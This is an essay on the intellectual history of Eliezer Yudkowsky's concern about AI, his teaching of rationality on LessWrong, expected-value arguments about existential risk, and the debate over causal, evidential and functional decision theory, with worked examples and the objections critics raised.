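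In the other sentence, about Newcomb's problem, he writes that anyone who says the winning strategy isn't the most rational one should check the meaning of her words as well as her reasoning. Rachel could do this and be no closer to agreeing with him. She would say that "winning", for her, means getting the most from the choice she actually faces, and that she did that on Monday.

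## Did the ideal of winning lead to the concern about AI, or the other way round?

For Yudkowsky, the concern about AI came first. When he wrote in January 2008 that rational agents should win, he had been thinking about how to build a superintelligence for more than ten years, and for about half of that time he had feared that it might kill everyone. He began teaching rationality to the public largely because so few people shared his concern. Readers who came to LessWrong for the rationality could start with the ideal of winning and arrive at the concern about AI, but only by adding several premises that the ideal doesn't contain.

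Most of the evidence about Yudkowsky's change of mind comes from essays he wrote in the autumn of 2008, about six years after the last of the main events. In the index to these essays, *Yudkowsky's Coming of Age* (2017), he presents them as an illustration of how irrational belief works, so he probably chose episodes that taught a lesson. He also says he remembers why things happened in his life better than the order they happened in. A few documents from the time of the events make it possible to check parts of his account.

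### The race to build a superintelligence

At nine, Yudkowsky read Jerry Pournelle's *A Step Farther Out*, a defence of technological progress against predictions of famine and exhausted resources. He writes in *Raised in Technophilia*, an essay reprinted on the website Read the Sequences, that he grew up thinking of technology's critics as the heirs of people who had opposed smallpox vaccination. By 1996 he wanted any kind of superintelligence as soon as possible. When someone asked how he knew that it would be moral, he thought the answer was obvious. He recalls in another essay on the site that he had used his intelligence to work out his own ethics, so he was sure a greater intelligence would arrive at better ethics.

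In 1997 he tried to prove that building a superintelligence was the right thing to do, and he used expected utility to do it. *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* gives the argument as he later remembered it. Suppose that life has meaning with probability p, and that if it has none, every outcome is worth 0. Then:

EU(act) = p × U(act, if life has meaning) + (1 − p) × 0

However small the probability p that life has meaning, it scales the value of every act equally and can't change which act is best. We can therefore act as though life has meaning. But people have argued for thousands of years about what that meaning is, so we need a superintelligence to find out. Someone might object that it would wipe out humanity. The young Yudkowsky answered that either this would be right, or nothing was right, in which case there was no reason not to build the superintelligence.

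Yudkowsky later found many flaws in this argument. The cancelling trick works just as well if every outcome is worth 100, so it had nothing to do with meaning. More seriously, he had assumed that any mind that worked out what was right would feel bound to do it. The episode is a problem for the view that calculating expected utility leads naturally to worry about AI, because he used the idea, though badly, to argue for hurrying.

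Yudkowsky first noticed the risk of extinction in 1997 or 1998, during an argument about molecular nanotechnology, the proposed engineering of machines atom by atom. Other enthusiasts said it would be easy to defend against with unbreakable walls of diamond. Yudkowsky pointed out that diamond doesn't withstand a nuclear weapon, and he realized that the survival of intelligent life was at stake. He concluded that someone had to develop AI before nanotechnology arrived. He already wanted to build AI as fast as possible, and this gave him another reason.

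An email from December 1998 supports this account. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher later known for his work on existential risk, had written that a superintelligence might be wicked, as some clever people are. He wanted its designers to give it strong moral drives and a high regard for human survival. Yudkowsky (1998) replied that this was "exactly the wrong answer", because designers might get the values wrong. He warned that an AI with too rigid a definition of "human" might keep people alive for billions of years, forbidden to change themselves and unable to die. He put the chance that imposed values would lead to paradise at 1%. He thought that an AI should look for the correct answers itself, and that it would be immoral to make sure it was kind to humans.

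By 1998 Yudkowsky understood that a badly specified goal could be disastrous, which is now a familiar worry in AI alignment. He took this risk as a reason not to specify any human goals, because he trusted a superintelligence to find the right goals.

### How he came to fear AI

MIRI opened in 2000 to build AI, and its first funder was Brian Atkins. In *That Tiny Note of Discord* Yudkowsky dates his first doubt to the same year. It occurred to him that some people might prefer an AI not to kill them even if life turned out to be meaningless. Using his theory, he could easily reply that if nothing is right, then it isn't right to respect people's preferences either. But Atkins was paying for the work and would presumably rather not die, and Yudkowsky didn't want to take his money under false pretences. He started working out what morality to give an AI in case it couldn't find one by itself.

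The result was *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), in which Yudkowsky set out to describe the design of a benevolent AI and how its psychology would differ from a human's. The document shows that he was working seriously on the problem by then, but by his later account he still regarded "Friendly AI" as a contingency plan for an unlikely event. He gave up his 1999 idea of a huge open-source project to build AI, but he still expected MIRI to start writing code as soon as it had the money. In *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth*, he says the gradual change harmed him because he never had to admit one large mistake, so he could adjust his arguments a little at a time and keep the same strategy.

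Yudkowsky stopped in late 2002. He looked back at his proposals from 1997 and saw that they would have killed everyone if they had worked at all. He had known in principle that a project could fail, but he hadn't felt that reality would let humanity die if he made a mistake in good faith. He decided that he wasn't ready to build anything. "And that was when my training as a rationalist began," he wrote in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*.

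The sentence is misleading on its own, because Yudkowsky had thought of himself as a rationalist for years. He knew that hypotheses had to be testable and that people shouldn't invent reasons for conclusions they already hold. He later called this "Traditional Rationality". It had failed to stop him in 1997, but he gives it some of the credit for the doubt in 2000, since it made him reluctant to drop an awkward question. In the years after that, he began to learn a stricter kind of rationality, based on experimental psychology and probability theory.

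### Kahneman, Tversky and Jaynes

According to *My Bayesian Enlightenment*, Yudkowsky first came across the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, who studied systematic errors in human judgement, through a web page of someone's slides on behavioural economics. The results surprised him so much that he wrote to ask whether the experiments were real, and the author sent him a scan of a 1973 paper. At the time, Yudkowsky read only what he could find online. This annoyed an acquaintance, who bought him the standard book on the subject.

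In experiments by Finucane and colleagues, people given information that made a technology's benefits seem larger also judged its risks to be smaller, although the information had nothing to do with risk. They seemed to judge both by a general feeling about whether the technology was good. In *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks*, Yudkowsky (2008) says he had made the same mistake. He had expected more benefit from AI than from nanotechnology or biotechnology, and had worried about it least. After studying the problems in detail, he still expected the most benefit from AI but now thought it the most dangerous, since a more powerful technology can do more harm as well as more good.

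E. T. Jaynes, a physicist who wrote *Probability Theory: The Logic of Science*, had a larger effect on how Yudkowsky thought AI should be built. Yudkowsky had already found that he reasoned as Jaynes did, for example about a mathematician who says, "I have two children, and at least one of them is a boy." Many people put the chance of two boys at 1/3, because boy-boy, boy-girl and girl-boy are equally likely. But a mother with one of each could just as well have mentioned the girl. The probability that she has two boys and makes the remark is 1/4 × 1 = 1/4, and the probability that she has one of each and makes it is 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, so the chance of two boys is 1/2. The answer would be 1/3 if someone had asked her whether at least one was a boy and she had said yes.

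Jaynes convinced Yudkowsky that such calculations follow laws, and that anyone who departs from them does worse as a result, even if she has to depart from them because the exact calculation is too long. Jaynes would work out a problem in several ways and show that every legitimate method gave the same answer. When someone reached a different answer, Jaynes found the faulty step. Yudkowsky compared this with the plans he heard from people who hoped to build a safe AI. No two plans agreed, and the people proposing them defended them by saying they couldn't see why the plans would fail. He thought this showed only how little they knew, and that his own plans were no better. From then on he wanted to use only designs he understood well enough to see why they had to be that way.

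Yudkowsky isn't sure whether he read Jaynes's book before or after his change of heart in 2002. If he read it before, it may have helped cause the change. If he read it after, it gave him a standard for work he already thought was dangerous. Either way, the new doctrine came after both his first doubt and his work on Friendly AI.

The argument also assumes that following a merely plausible plan would be fatal. This doesn't follow from probability theory, or from the fact that such a plan isn't known to be safe. Yudkowsky believed it because he thought that only a tiny fraction of possible AI designs would be good for people, so a designer who relied on guesswork would almost certainly miss them. Someone who reasons exactly as Jaynes recommended could reject this claim about AI.

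Caution was also risky if other people were less cautious. In the discussion under *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, warned that someone who tried to solve safety without a concrete AI design would probably miss important things. He also expected solving safety to take longer than building a powerful AI, so the careful project would come second. Another reader replied that finishing first is pointless if the plan doesn't lead to a good outcome. Both points seem right. Careful researchers who finish late can help only if others adopt their work, which gave Yudkowsky a reason to persuade people outside MIRI.

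### Why he taught rationality to the public

In June 2006, five months before Overcoming Bias opened, Yudkowsky sent several mailing lists his drafts of two chapters, one on cognitive biases and one on AI, for a book on global catastrophes. In *Two draft papers* (2006), he advised anyone who meant to read both to start with the one on biases. The mailing lists included ones for transhumanists, who hope to use technology to overcome human limitations, for MIRI's volunteers, and for discussion of general AI. Many of the first people to read him on biases were therefore already interested in AI.

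Yudkowsky (2006) had redrafted the chapter on biases by the end of August, and it appeared in the book two years later. In it he explains why people might neglect the risk of extinction even if it were large. People judge how likely something is partly by how easily they can recall examples, and nobody can recall an extinction. People on flood plains treat the worst flood they remember as the worst that can happen. People also tend to underestimate the chance that at least one of several independent events will happen. Extinction could come from any of several causes, including some that nobody has thought of. If there were seven independent threats, each with a 10% chance of killing everyone, the chance that at least one did so would be 1 − 0.9⁷, or about 52%.

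Yudkowsky also cites an experiment on group behavior. When smoke came under the door of a room, 75% of people who were alone reported it, but only 10% did when sitting with two actors who ignored it. He suggests that people who ask why nobody is doing anything about existential risk may be watching each other in the same way. Larger death tolls may also change how people think. He writes that he had noticed people who would never hurt a child respond to the idea of extinction by wondering whether humanity deserved to survive.

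None of this shows that any particular catastrophe is likely. Several of the biases could also make people worry too much. A detailed story about AI taking over may seem more probable than it is, just as people thought Bill was more likely to be an accountant who plays jazz than to play jazz. Experts are overconfident too. Yudkowsky warns that any true but uncomfortable idea will resemble some psychological error, and says that to find the annual chance of an asteroid strike one has to study astronomy. By his own standard, the chapter could remove some bad reasons for ignoring AI, but the case for worrying about it had to come from studying AI.

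In the spring of 2009, Yudkowsky explained in *Rationality: Common Interest of Many Causes* why he had started teaching rationality. Many causes, he wrote, need supporters who are a little more rational than usual, and MIRI was an extreme case. After "years of bogging down", he had given up on the direct approach and turned to "creating rationalists". He expected some of them to have no interest in his project, and said this was fine. Campaigners for atheism or legal marijuana could teach rationality as well, and each cause would gain some supporters from the others' work. For this to succeed, the campaigners had to be willing to stop talking about their own cause for a while, even if they thought it was the best in the world.

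He gave similar reasons in 2011. He said that saving the world through AI research couldn't compete with a charity for kittens with rare diseases unless the audience understood why the more appealing option was the wrong one. He added that MIRI had grown faster and attracted more interesting people since he had gone back to basics. This is his own assessment, and he had no comparison to support it, but it makes his purpose clear.

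Concern about AI was a large part of why LessWrong existed, and the slogan about winning came partly from the same source, since Yudkowsky's interest in Newcomb's problem grew out of his work on self-modifying AI. But the teaching was more than bait, because a person can learn from it to check her beliefs and keep her own goals, and the 2009 essay invites her to. The essay even advises against telling people that one's project does the most good per dollar, because the claim discourages donors and starts quarrels. Some readers did compare projects by how much good they do per dollar, though, and those who did often ended up worrying about extinction.

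### From winning to existential risk

They reason that a rational person tries to achieve what she values, and that she values the lives of other people, including strangers. On this view, the value of saving lives is proportional to their number, and a chance of saving them is worth that number multiplied by the probability of success. Extinction would kill everyone, so even a very small reduction in its probability is worth a great many lives. She should compare reducing that risk with the other things she could do, and choose whichever has the most value.

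There are about 8 billion people, so reducing the probability of extinction by one in a million saves 8,000,000,000 × 0.000001 = 8,000 lives in expectation. The project will almost certainly save nobody, but there is one chance in a million that it will save everyone.

To see how much depends on the probability, suppose the project costs $40 million and the same money could go to a charity that saves a life for every $5,000.

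| Reduction in the probability of extinction | Expected lives saved | Cost per expected life |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 800,000 | $50 |
| 1 in 1 million | 8,000 | $5,000 |
| 1 in 100 million | 80 | $500,000 |
| 1 in 10 billion | 0.8 | $50 million |

At one in a million, the project and the charity do equally well. At one in 10,000 the project is a hundred times better, and at one in 100 million it is a hundred times worse. Nobody can observe which figure is right for a project, since humanity will either survive or not, and few people have reliable intuitions about the difference between these numbers. Extinction is important because of the size of the population, but whether the project is worth funding depends on its estimated effect.

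The project might also increase the risk. If it has a 60% chance of lowering the risk by one in a million and a 40% chance of raising it by the same amount, its expected value falls from 8,000 lives saved to 1,600. If the chances are reversed, the expected result is a loss of 1,600 lives. Yudkowsky, for example, first planned to hurry AI to save humanity from nanotechnology, and later concluded that his AI would have killed everyone.

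Some people also count future generations. If 100 more generations of the same size would otherwise have lived, a one-in-a-million reduction is worth another 800,000 lives. This assumes that it is bad if people never come to exist. Many philosophers reject that moral belief, but they can still use the figure of 8,000.

A person can follow the ideal of winning without caring about strangers. Suppose a woman cares only about her own survival and would pay $10 to avoid a one-in-a-million chance of death. She should pay $10 for the project. Someone who cared as much about each of 8 billion people would pay $80 billion. Both may be instrumentally rational, though they would lead very different lives.

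A reporter for The New Atlantis (2009) made this objection after hearing Yudkowsky speak at a conference in New York. Yudkowsky had asked why the nation spends millions on football and so little on threats to its existence, and concluded that we are crazy. The reporter replied that people disagree about which threats matter, that such questions involve values beyond the reach of "mere rationality", and that if we spent everything on survival we would lose sight of what we live for. The point about values is correct, but the objection works better against the word "crazy" than against spending more on these threats. Whether an asteroid is on its way is a question of fact. People also have to survive to play football, and nobody has to give it up to spend more on looking for asteroids.

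The evidence on "scope neglect" concerns the next premise, that the value of saving lives is proportional to their number. Researchers asked three groups how much they would pay to keep migrating birds from drowning in oil ponds. On average, people offered $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 to save 20,000, and $88 to save 200,000. In another study, a 600-fold increase in the risk from drinking water raised what people would pay only about fourfold. Yudkowsky reports the usual explanation, that people picture a single oil-soaked bird and pay according to how the picture makes them feel.

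Each group in the bird study saw only one number, so no individual gave inconsistent answers. A theory that takes people's values as given also provides no grounds for saying they should care more about birds, but it can be used to check whether their spending matches what they would want after thinking about it. Most people who saw all three numbers would probably agree that saving 200,000 birds is much better than saving 2,000, and would then have to explain why they'd pay only $8 more for it. They could agree that it is much better without agreeing that it is exactly 100 times better.

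Yudkowsky used a choice between two rescues to defend the premise about probability. One option saves 400 people for certain. The other has a 90% chance of saving 500 and a 10% chance of saving nobody, so it saves 450 on average. He thought people should take the second. In the discussion under *Something to Protect* (2008), an anonymous reader said he would take the gamble if he faced the choice repeatedly, but would save the 400 if he faced it only once. Another reader answered that many people face such choices once each, and if they all followed his policy, far fewer people would survive.

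This is a good reply for ordinary rescues. If 1,000 people each face the choice, the cautious policy saves 400,000 lives and the gamble saves about 450,000. If the rescues are independent, the second total will almost never differ from 450,000 by more than about 15,000, so there is little risk in taking the gamble 1,000 times.

The same reader then changed the numbers so that one option saves 4 people for certain and the other has a 0.00000009% chance of saving 5 billion. The second still saves more people on average, 4.5 compared with 4. He said he had once refused this bet, but Yudkowsky had converted him. The argument from repetition doesn't help much here, though, because there won't be a billion independent attempts to save humanity. Anyone who takes this bet has to accept expected value as the right guide even when they will almost certainly achieve nothing. Another commenter pointed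 out that Yudkowsky had already made such a choice, since he could have become a firefighter and almost certainly prevented several deaths in the next year.

### Something to protect

An argument about expected lives doesn't usually make people change careers, but Yudkowsky added three ideas that could. In *Something to Protect* he wrote that a rationalist needs something she values more than "rationality". A person who cares mostly about being rational may cling to methods that only look rational, but someone trying to protect something has a reason to notice when those methods fail.

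"Shut up and multiply", a phrase from the same period, means that when people's feelings disagree with the calculation, they should multiply the number of lives by the probability and go by the result. One reader worried that if he took the 90% gamble and it failed, people who trusted their intuitions would blame him for 500 deaths. Yudkowsky answered that if this really bothered him, he hadn't yet found his "something to protect". He explained that fear of what others think holds people to old habits, and that only a stronger motive will overcome it.

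Heroic responsibility comes from *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a novel Yudkowsky began publishing online in 2010. Harry believes that he is responsible for how things turn out, regardless of the rules or who is in charge. To him, telling a teacher about a danger isn't enough if the teacher does nothing. LessWrong now also files *Something to Protect* under heroic responsibility. The idea is a remedy for the behaviour of people in the smoky room. It also turns "somebody should work on this" into "I should", which the calculation supports only for someone whose own work would make enough difference.

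These ideas could motivate any cause, and Yudkowsky deliberately left his own out of the essay. When a reader complained that he never saw where Yudkowsky used his rationality, Yudkowsky replied that mentioning his cause would have turned the essay into propaganda, and referred the reader to his website. Another reader, who had no great cause, asked whether he was doomed, since desperately wanting to believe true things apparently wasn't enough. Yudkowsky said he couldn't answer from experience, because his own cause "just fell into my lap". That fits the rest of his history, in which he had the cause before the theory of why people need one.

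Yudkowsky valued practical aims because they expose mistakes, but existential risk is harder to use for this purpose. He said in the same discussion that he wouldn't get feedback on his final success or failure for at least another ten years, while someone protecting a child finds out much sooner whether her methods work. Thirteen years after the discussion, a reader asked him what the feedback had been. Somebody else replied "Not good, I'm afraid" several years after that.

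### Pascal's mugging

Yudkowsky himself described the best-known problem with multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous stakes. He called it Pascal's mugging, after Blaise Pascal's argument that even a small chance of infinite reward is reason enough to believe in God. In his 2007 version, a stranger asks for five dollars and threatens to use magic powers from outside our universe to kill an unimaginable number of people if he doesn't get it. He is almost certainly lying. But suppose we think there is one chance in 10²⁰ that he isn't, and he threatens 10³⁰ people. The expected number of deaths is 10¹⁰, more than the population of the Earth, so it seems we should pay. If we lower the probability to one in 10⁴⁰, he can threaten 10⁵⁰ people. He can easily name larger numbers, so we need a reason to lower the probability as fast as the number of people grows.

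The economist Robin Hanson suggested an answer to Pascal's mugging. If N people are in danger, very few people can be in a position to decide what happens to all of them, so the probability that a particular person is in that position should fall roughly in proportion to 1/N. The lower probability then cancels out the larger number of people, and the mugger gains nothing by making a bigger threat. Commenters on *Something to Protect* argued about whether this works, and one asked why it should matter if the mugger threatened everyone. This reasoning is also awkward for someone who wants to count future generations, because it implies that we should be more sceptical of people who say their work will decide whether trillions are ever born.

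A limit on how much any outcome can matter would also remove the reason to pay the mugger. Yudkowsky wouldn't accept this, since he didn't think his own values had such a limit. Another reader appealed to winning, writing that paying the mugger was a losing strategy, so any "rationality" that led to paying wasn't rational. Most people would agree that they shouldn't pay. But given the probabilities in the story, people who pay do better on average, so calling payment a losing strategy assumes that the average is the wrong measure. The reader admitted in the same comment that he hadn't worked out an answer.

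Defenders of work on existential risk usually reply that their case is not a mugging. People wear seat belts on journeys where the chance of dying is less than one in a million, and nobody thinks this is fanatical. Yudkowsky has also come to believe that extinction through AI is likely, so his case doesn't depend on a tiny probability. This is a good answer to the charge that the whole subject is a mugging, but it doesn't settle how much one donor or researcher can do. Even if the risk is 50%, the chance that a particular donation averts the disaster may be extremely small. We also know that seat belts work because there have been enough crashes to measure their effect, and there is no such record for efforts to prevent extinction through AI.

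### Should we take the estimates literally?

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued in 2011 that people shouldn't take such estimates at face value, even if the person who made them was honest and unbiased. A rough estimate is evidence about how much good a project does, and we should combine it with what we already know about similar projects. If both our prior knowledge and the error in the estimate follow normal distributions, the result is an average of the two, in which each counts in proportion to its precision:

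Adjusted value = (m/s² + x/e²) ÷ (1/s² + 1/e²)

Here m is the value of a typical project, s is how widely projects vary around it, x is the new estimate, and e is its likely error. Suppose a typical project does 1 unit of good per dollar, with a standard deviation of 1. A careful study finds that project A does 3 units, with a likely error of 1. Its adjusted value is (1 + 3) ÷ 2 = 2. A rough calculation puts project B at 1,000 units, with a likely error of 1,000. Its adjusted value is about 1.001. We should prefer A, although B's original estimate is more than 300 times larger.

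The formula explains why a well-informed person might ignore an astonishing claim that she can't refute. It also explains why he thought donors should look for better evidence, since a good estimate gets more weight when its error is smaller.

The result for project B depends heavily on assuming a normal distribution, in which projects 1,000 times better than average almost never exist. But a few projects, such as the campaign that eradicated smallpox, have probably done vastly more good than most. If our prior distribution allows for such projects, a large estimate should shift our beliefs more. The size of the shift depends on how common we think they are, so the two sides can agree about the mathematics and still disagree about AI. Karnofsky's argument doesn't exclude AI as a cause, and he later made it a priority at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, some years after his unfavourable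 assessment of MIRI in 2012.

### What LessWrong's readers feared

If the ideal of winning led readily to concern about AI, we might expect LessWrong's readers to have named AI as the greatest danger from early on. The forum's surveys allow a rough test. About 1,090 people answered the survey reported in *2011 Survey Results*, more than six times as many as in 2009. Respondents were asked which disaster was most likely to kill more than 90% of humanity before 2100.

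In the 2012 survey, almost a third of respondents chose a pandemic, natural or engineered, nearly twice as many as chose the next most popular answer. In a survey from around that time, about one in seven chose AI. So more than three years after the forum opened, most survey respondents hadn't adopted its founder's main fear, or at least didn't rank it first.

The question doesn't quite measure what people thought was most worth working on. Someone who expected superintelligence in the 22nd century would have to name another disaster, however much AI worried them. One reader pointed out that a catastrophe that kills 95% of people isn't an existential risk if the survivors recover, but one that kills 5% could be if it permanently limits humanity's future. Someone might also think a pandemic was more likely but still work on AI because fewer people were working on it.

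One in seven is still a high proportion. Another reader remarked on this at the time and suggested that communities formed around a subject tend to contain people who think it is the most important one. Yudkowsky had first sent his work on biases to people who were already interested in AI, and some of them presumably followed him to LessWrong. The surveys didn't track how individuals changed their minds, so they can't distinguish readers whom the Sequences persuaded from those who arrived already worried. The surveys also came a decade before capable chatbots reached the public, and people who joined the forum after that could learn to fear AI by using it.

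## How did the standard of winning shape theories of artificial agents?

In 2008, Yudkowsky claimed that an AI built to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem would rewrite itself to take only one. This turned a puzzle in philosophy into a question about AI design, because the rule a programmer writes may not be the rule the machine ends up following. In the same essay, reprinted on Read the Sequences, he pointed out that a program with access to its own source code can very easily commit itself. Without advance information about the puzzle's form, the program would have to become the kind of agent that does well on such puzzles in general. He wanted to know what that agent was like and whether anyone could specify it mathematically.

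Starting a machine with causal decision theory and letting it repair itself would not replace this work, because the machine's rewrite can affect only predictions that others make afterwards. Suppose it rewrites itself at noon on Monday. The new version takes one box if Omega examines it on Tuesday, but if Omega examined it on Sunday, it still takes both boxes and finds box B empty, although the two puzzles are otherwise identical.

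In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) count this inconsistency against causal decision theory, because they think a correct theory should endorse its own use. James Joyce, the philosopher who told Rachel's story, accepts the inconsistency and considers it rational. He can say that the theory picks the act with the best effects on each day, Monday and Friday, and that the effects changed in between. But a designer still has a machine that loses to anyone who obtained an early copy of its code.

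### Timeless, updateless and functional decision theory

Yudkowsky published an alternative, timeless decision theory, in 2010. An agent that follows it chooses as if it were determining the output of the abstract computation it runs, everywhere that computation is run. Yudkowsky and Soares explain the idea with two calculators on opposite sides of the world. If one shows 7336 as the sum of 6288 and 1048, we can be fairly sure that the other will too, although neither affects the other. Omega's model of a player is like the second calculator. If the player's reasoning leads her to take one box, an accurate model of that reasoning will have produced the same choice.

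Wei Dai, a cryptographer, proposed updateless decision theory on LessWrong in 2009. His agent chooses a whole policy, meaning a rule for what to do in response to each thing it might observe, and picks the policy that looks best before it has observed anything. Updateless and timeless agents act differently in a puzzle known as counterfactual mugging. Omega tosses a fair coin. On tails it asks the agent for $100. On heads it gives the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on tails. When the coin lands tails, a timeless agent takes the result as settled and keeps its money. An updateless agent compares the expected values of the policies before the toss. Paying was worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950 and refusing was worth nothing, so it pays the $100 even though it knows it will get nothing back.

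By 2015 Yudkowsky thought Dai's theory did better than his own, and he referred readers to a MIRI report by Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein, *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015), for an up-to-date discussion of both. In 2017 he and Soares introduced functional decision theory, which keeps the two theories' shared idea that an agent should ask which output of its own decision procedure would lead to the best outcome. They prefer a version that chooses among policies, as Dai's does.

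We can write the main theories in nearly the same form. Each tells the agent to choose the act *a* that gives the largest value of:

- Evidential: E(V | Act = a)
- Causal: E(V | do(Act = a))
- Functional: E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a))

V is the value of the outcome, and E is the average the agent expects. For simplicity, the first two lines leave out what the agent has observed. The first line gives the value the agent would expect on learning that its act is *a*. In the other lines, "do" means setting something by hand and changing only what depends on it. A causal agent imagines setting its physical act. A functional agent imagines setting the output of its decision procedure, which takes in the agent's probabilities P, a diagram G of what depends on what, and the agent's observations x. The procedure appears in its own formula because the agent is considering the output of this same calculation.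 In Newcomb's problem, G contains a link from that output to Omega's prediction, so changing the output changes what is in the box.

### Playing against an exact copy

An AI can meet a copy of itself far more easily than a person can. Suppose a program plays the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy that has the same information. They can't communicate, and each wants only its own money. The program's winnings are:

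| | Copy cooperates | Copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| Program cooperates | $3 | $0 |
| Program defects | $5 | $1 |

A causal agent assigns the same probability *p* to the copy cooperating, whichever act it considers. Cooperating is then worth 3p dollars, and defecting is worth 5p + 1 × (1 − p) = 1 + 4p dollars. Defecting is worth 1 + p dollars more whatever the value of *p*, so the program defects. The copy makes the same calculation, and each receives $1.

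An agent that follows functional decision theory chooses the output of the program that both players run. If the output is "cooperate", both cooperate and the agent gets $3, and if it is "defect", both defect and the agent gets $1. The agent therefore cooperates. It doesn't consider the $5 for defecting while the other player cooperates, because no output of the shared program could produce that result.

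The copy needn't be perfect. If it makes the same choice with probability *r* and the opposite choice otherwise, cooperating is worth 3r and defecting is worth r + 5 × (1 − r) = 5 − 4r. Cooperating is better when *r* exceeds 5/7, or about 71%. For a functional agent, the match also has to come from similar reasoning, so it wouldn't cooperate with a stranger merely because they had happened to agree in the past.

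Evidential decision theory also recommends cooperating, because cooperating is evidence that the copy will too. Yudkowsky and Soares wanted a theory that would recommend cooperating here and still tell Susan to smoke when smoking doesn't cause her illness. Functional decision theory does both, because a predictor's forecast depends on how an agent decides and a medical condition doesn't.

They also claim an advantage over both older theories in a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A driver finds someone dying in the desert and offers a lift in return for $1,000, to be paid in town. The driver can't enforce the deal but detects lies with 99% accuracy. Once in town, the traveller has nothing to gain by paying, so causal and evidential agents don't pay. They know this in the desert, so a promise to pay would be a lie, which the driver would probably detect. If death is as bad as losing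 $1 million, someone who would pay loses 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,990 on average, compared with 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000 for someone who wouldn't.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that paying the driver is equivalent to leaving $1,000 behind in the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, yet many people would pay the driver and take both boxes. They attribute the inconsistency to how the stories are told. Another explanation is that the traveller has a moral reason to pay, because she made a promise to someone who saved her life, and she has no such reason to leave the $1,000. But they also argue that an evidential agent facing the transparent boxes would pay for a blindfold, because it will take one box if it can't see the million and both if it can. It is odd for a rational agent to pay to avoid free and accurate information.

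The paper acknowledges a large gap in functional decision theory: it has no satisfactory account of how to reason about what would happen if a program gave a different output. A program that outputs "cooperate" does so by logical necessity, so asking what would happen if it output "defect" is like asking what would follow if 6288 + 1048 were some other number. The paper calls this gap the theory's main drawback compared with causal decision theory. It also points out that mathematicians reason comfortably about conjectures that may turn out to be contradictions, and that people manage to think about what others would have predicted.

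Researchers at MIRI found that the gap could cause problems even without a predictor. Suppose a program chooses between $5 and $10 by searching for proofs about what it will get. If it could prove that it takes the $5, it could also prove "if I take the $10, I get nothing", because in logic any "if" statement with a false first half is true. It would then take the $5, which makes the statement it proved true. A theory meant for machines has to exclude this reasoning, even though a person would never be tempted by it.

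### Blackmail and the bomb

Wolfgang Schwarz, a philosopher at the University of Edinburgh, refereed the paper for a philosophy journal and published his objections on his blog in 2018. In one of his examples, a person can escape ruin with a single $1 payment to a blackmailer. Schwarz thinks she should obviously pay. Under functional decision theory, she should refuse, because blackmailers don't target people they expect to refuse. But she is already being blackmailed, and Schwarz doesn't see how the advantages of not being blackmailed could matter to her now.

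The theory's advice depends on how well the blackmailer can predict her. Suppose ruin would cost her $1 million and he makes his threat only when he expects her to pay. If he is wrong 1% of the time, a person who always refuses loses $10,000 on average, while one who always pays loses about $1, so she should pay. At a price of $1, refusing is the better policy only if he is wrong less than about once in a million times. If he asks for $100,000, refusing is better if he is wrong less than about 9% of the time. The theory therefore advises accepting ruin to save a dollar, which Schwarz finds absurd, only when the blackmailer is almost infallible. His objection still applies in that case.

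Schwarz also imagines a man who knows that having children would make him miserable, though he would rather exist in misery than not exist. He believes his father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If the theory recommended against having children, he would probably never have been born, so it recommends having them. Among people who exist, those who follow functional decision theory here are worse off than those who follow causal decision theory. A defender of functional decision theory has to count people who were never born among the losers, which is a strange way to compare the two theories.

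William MacAskill, a philosopher and one of the founders of effective altruism, posted the best-known objection to functional decision theory on LessWrong in 2019. In his example, a woman must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb that will burn her to death if she takes it. The right box is empty, and taking it costs $100. A predictor, long dead, put the bomb in the left box if and only if she expected the woman to take the right one, and she left a note saying she had expected that. The predictor is wrong once in a trillion trillion times. The woman is the last person in the universe, so nobody will ever predict her behaviour again. MacAskill thinks she should take the right box and pay the $100, but under functional decision theory she should take the left box.

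To see why, we can compare the policies before the predictor acts. If the woman would give up $1 trillion to avoid burning, a policy of taking the left box whether or not it holds a bomb costs her an average of 10¹² × 10⁻²⁴ dollars, or a trillionth of a dollar, because she meets a bomb only when the predictor fails. Under a policy of taking the right box, she nearly always pays $100. Defenders of the theory reply that MacAskill picked the one case in a trillion trillion where the better policy goes wrong, and that any policy looks bad if we judge it by its rarest failure. Some add that a real person who read such a note should doubt either the note or the predictor's record.

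MacAskill stipulates that those doubts don't apply, and the woman can see the bomb, so what would have happened in the other cases can't help her. As in Rachel's case, the question is whether we judge acts or methods, but here following the better method means a horrible death instead of giving up $1,000. I expect most people who accepted the principle in Newcomb's problem would hesitate here. The example is less awkward for someone designing a machine, because she has to choose its policy before any predictor examines it. She can agree that this policy is the best one to install and still think that the act it produces beside the bomb is irrational.

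MacAskill also doubted that there is a fact about which systems are running the same procedure. He imagined a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign wherever ours shows none, and the reverse. It might be doing the same sums in a different notation, or it might be doing different sums. If there is no fact about which it is doing, there is also no fact about what depends on the agent's decision. Abram Demski, then a researcher at MIRI, replied that the vagueness was partly deliberate, because functional decision theory was an umbrella term for a family of theories. A programmer would still need one of those theories specified in full.

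### The AI as a maximiser

Researchers around LessWrong also adopted the existing view that a very capable AI would have a utility function and act to maximise its expected value. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1944 that anyone whose preferences among gambles meet four conditions can be described as maximising expected utility, and AI textbooks already defined rational agents in a similar way. Yudkowsky argued for this view of advanced AI on the grounds that a capable agent wouldn't keep losing things it wants for no reason.

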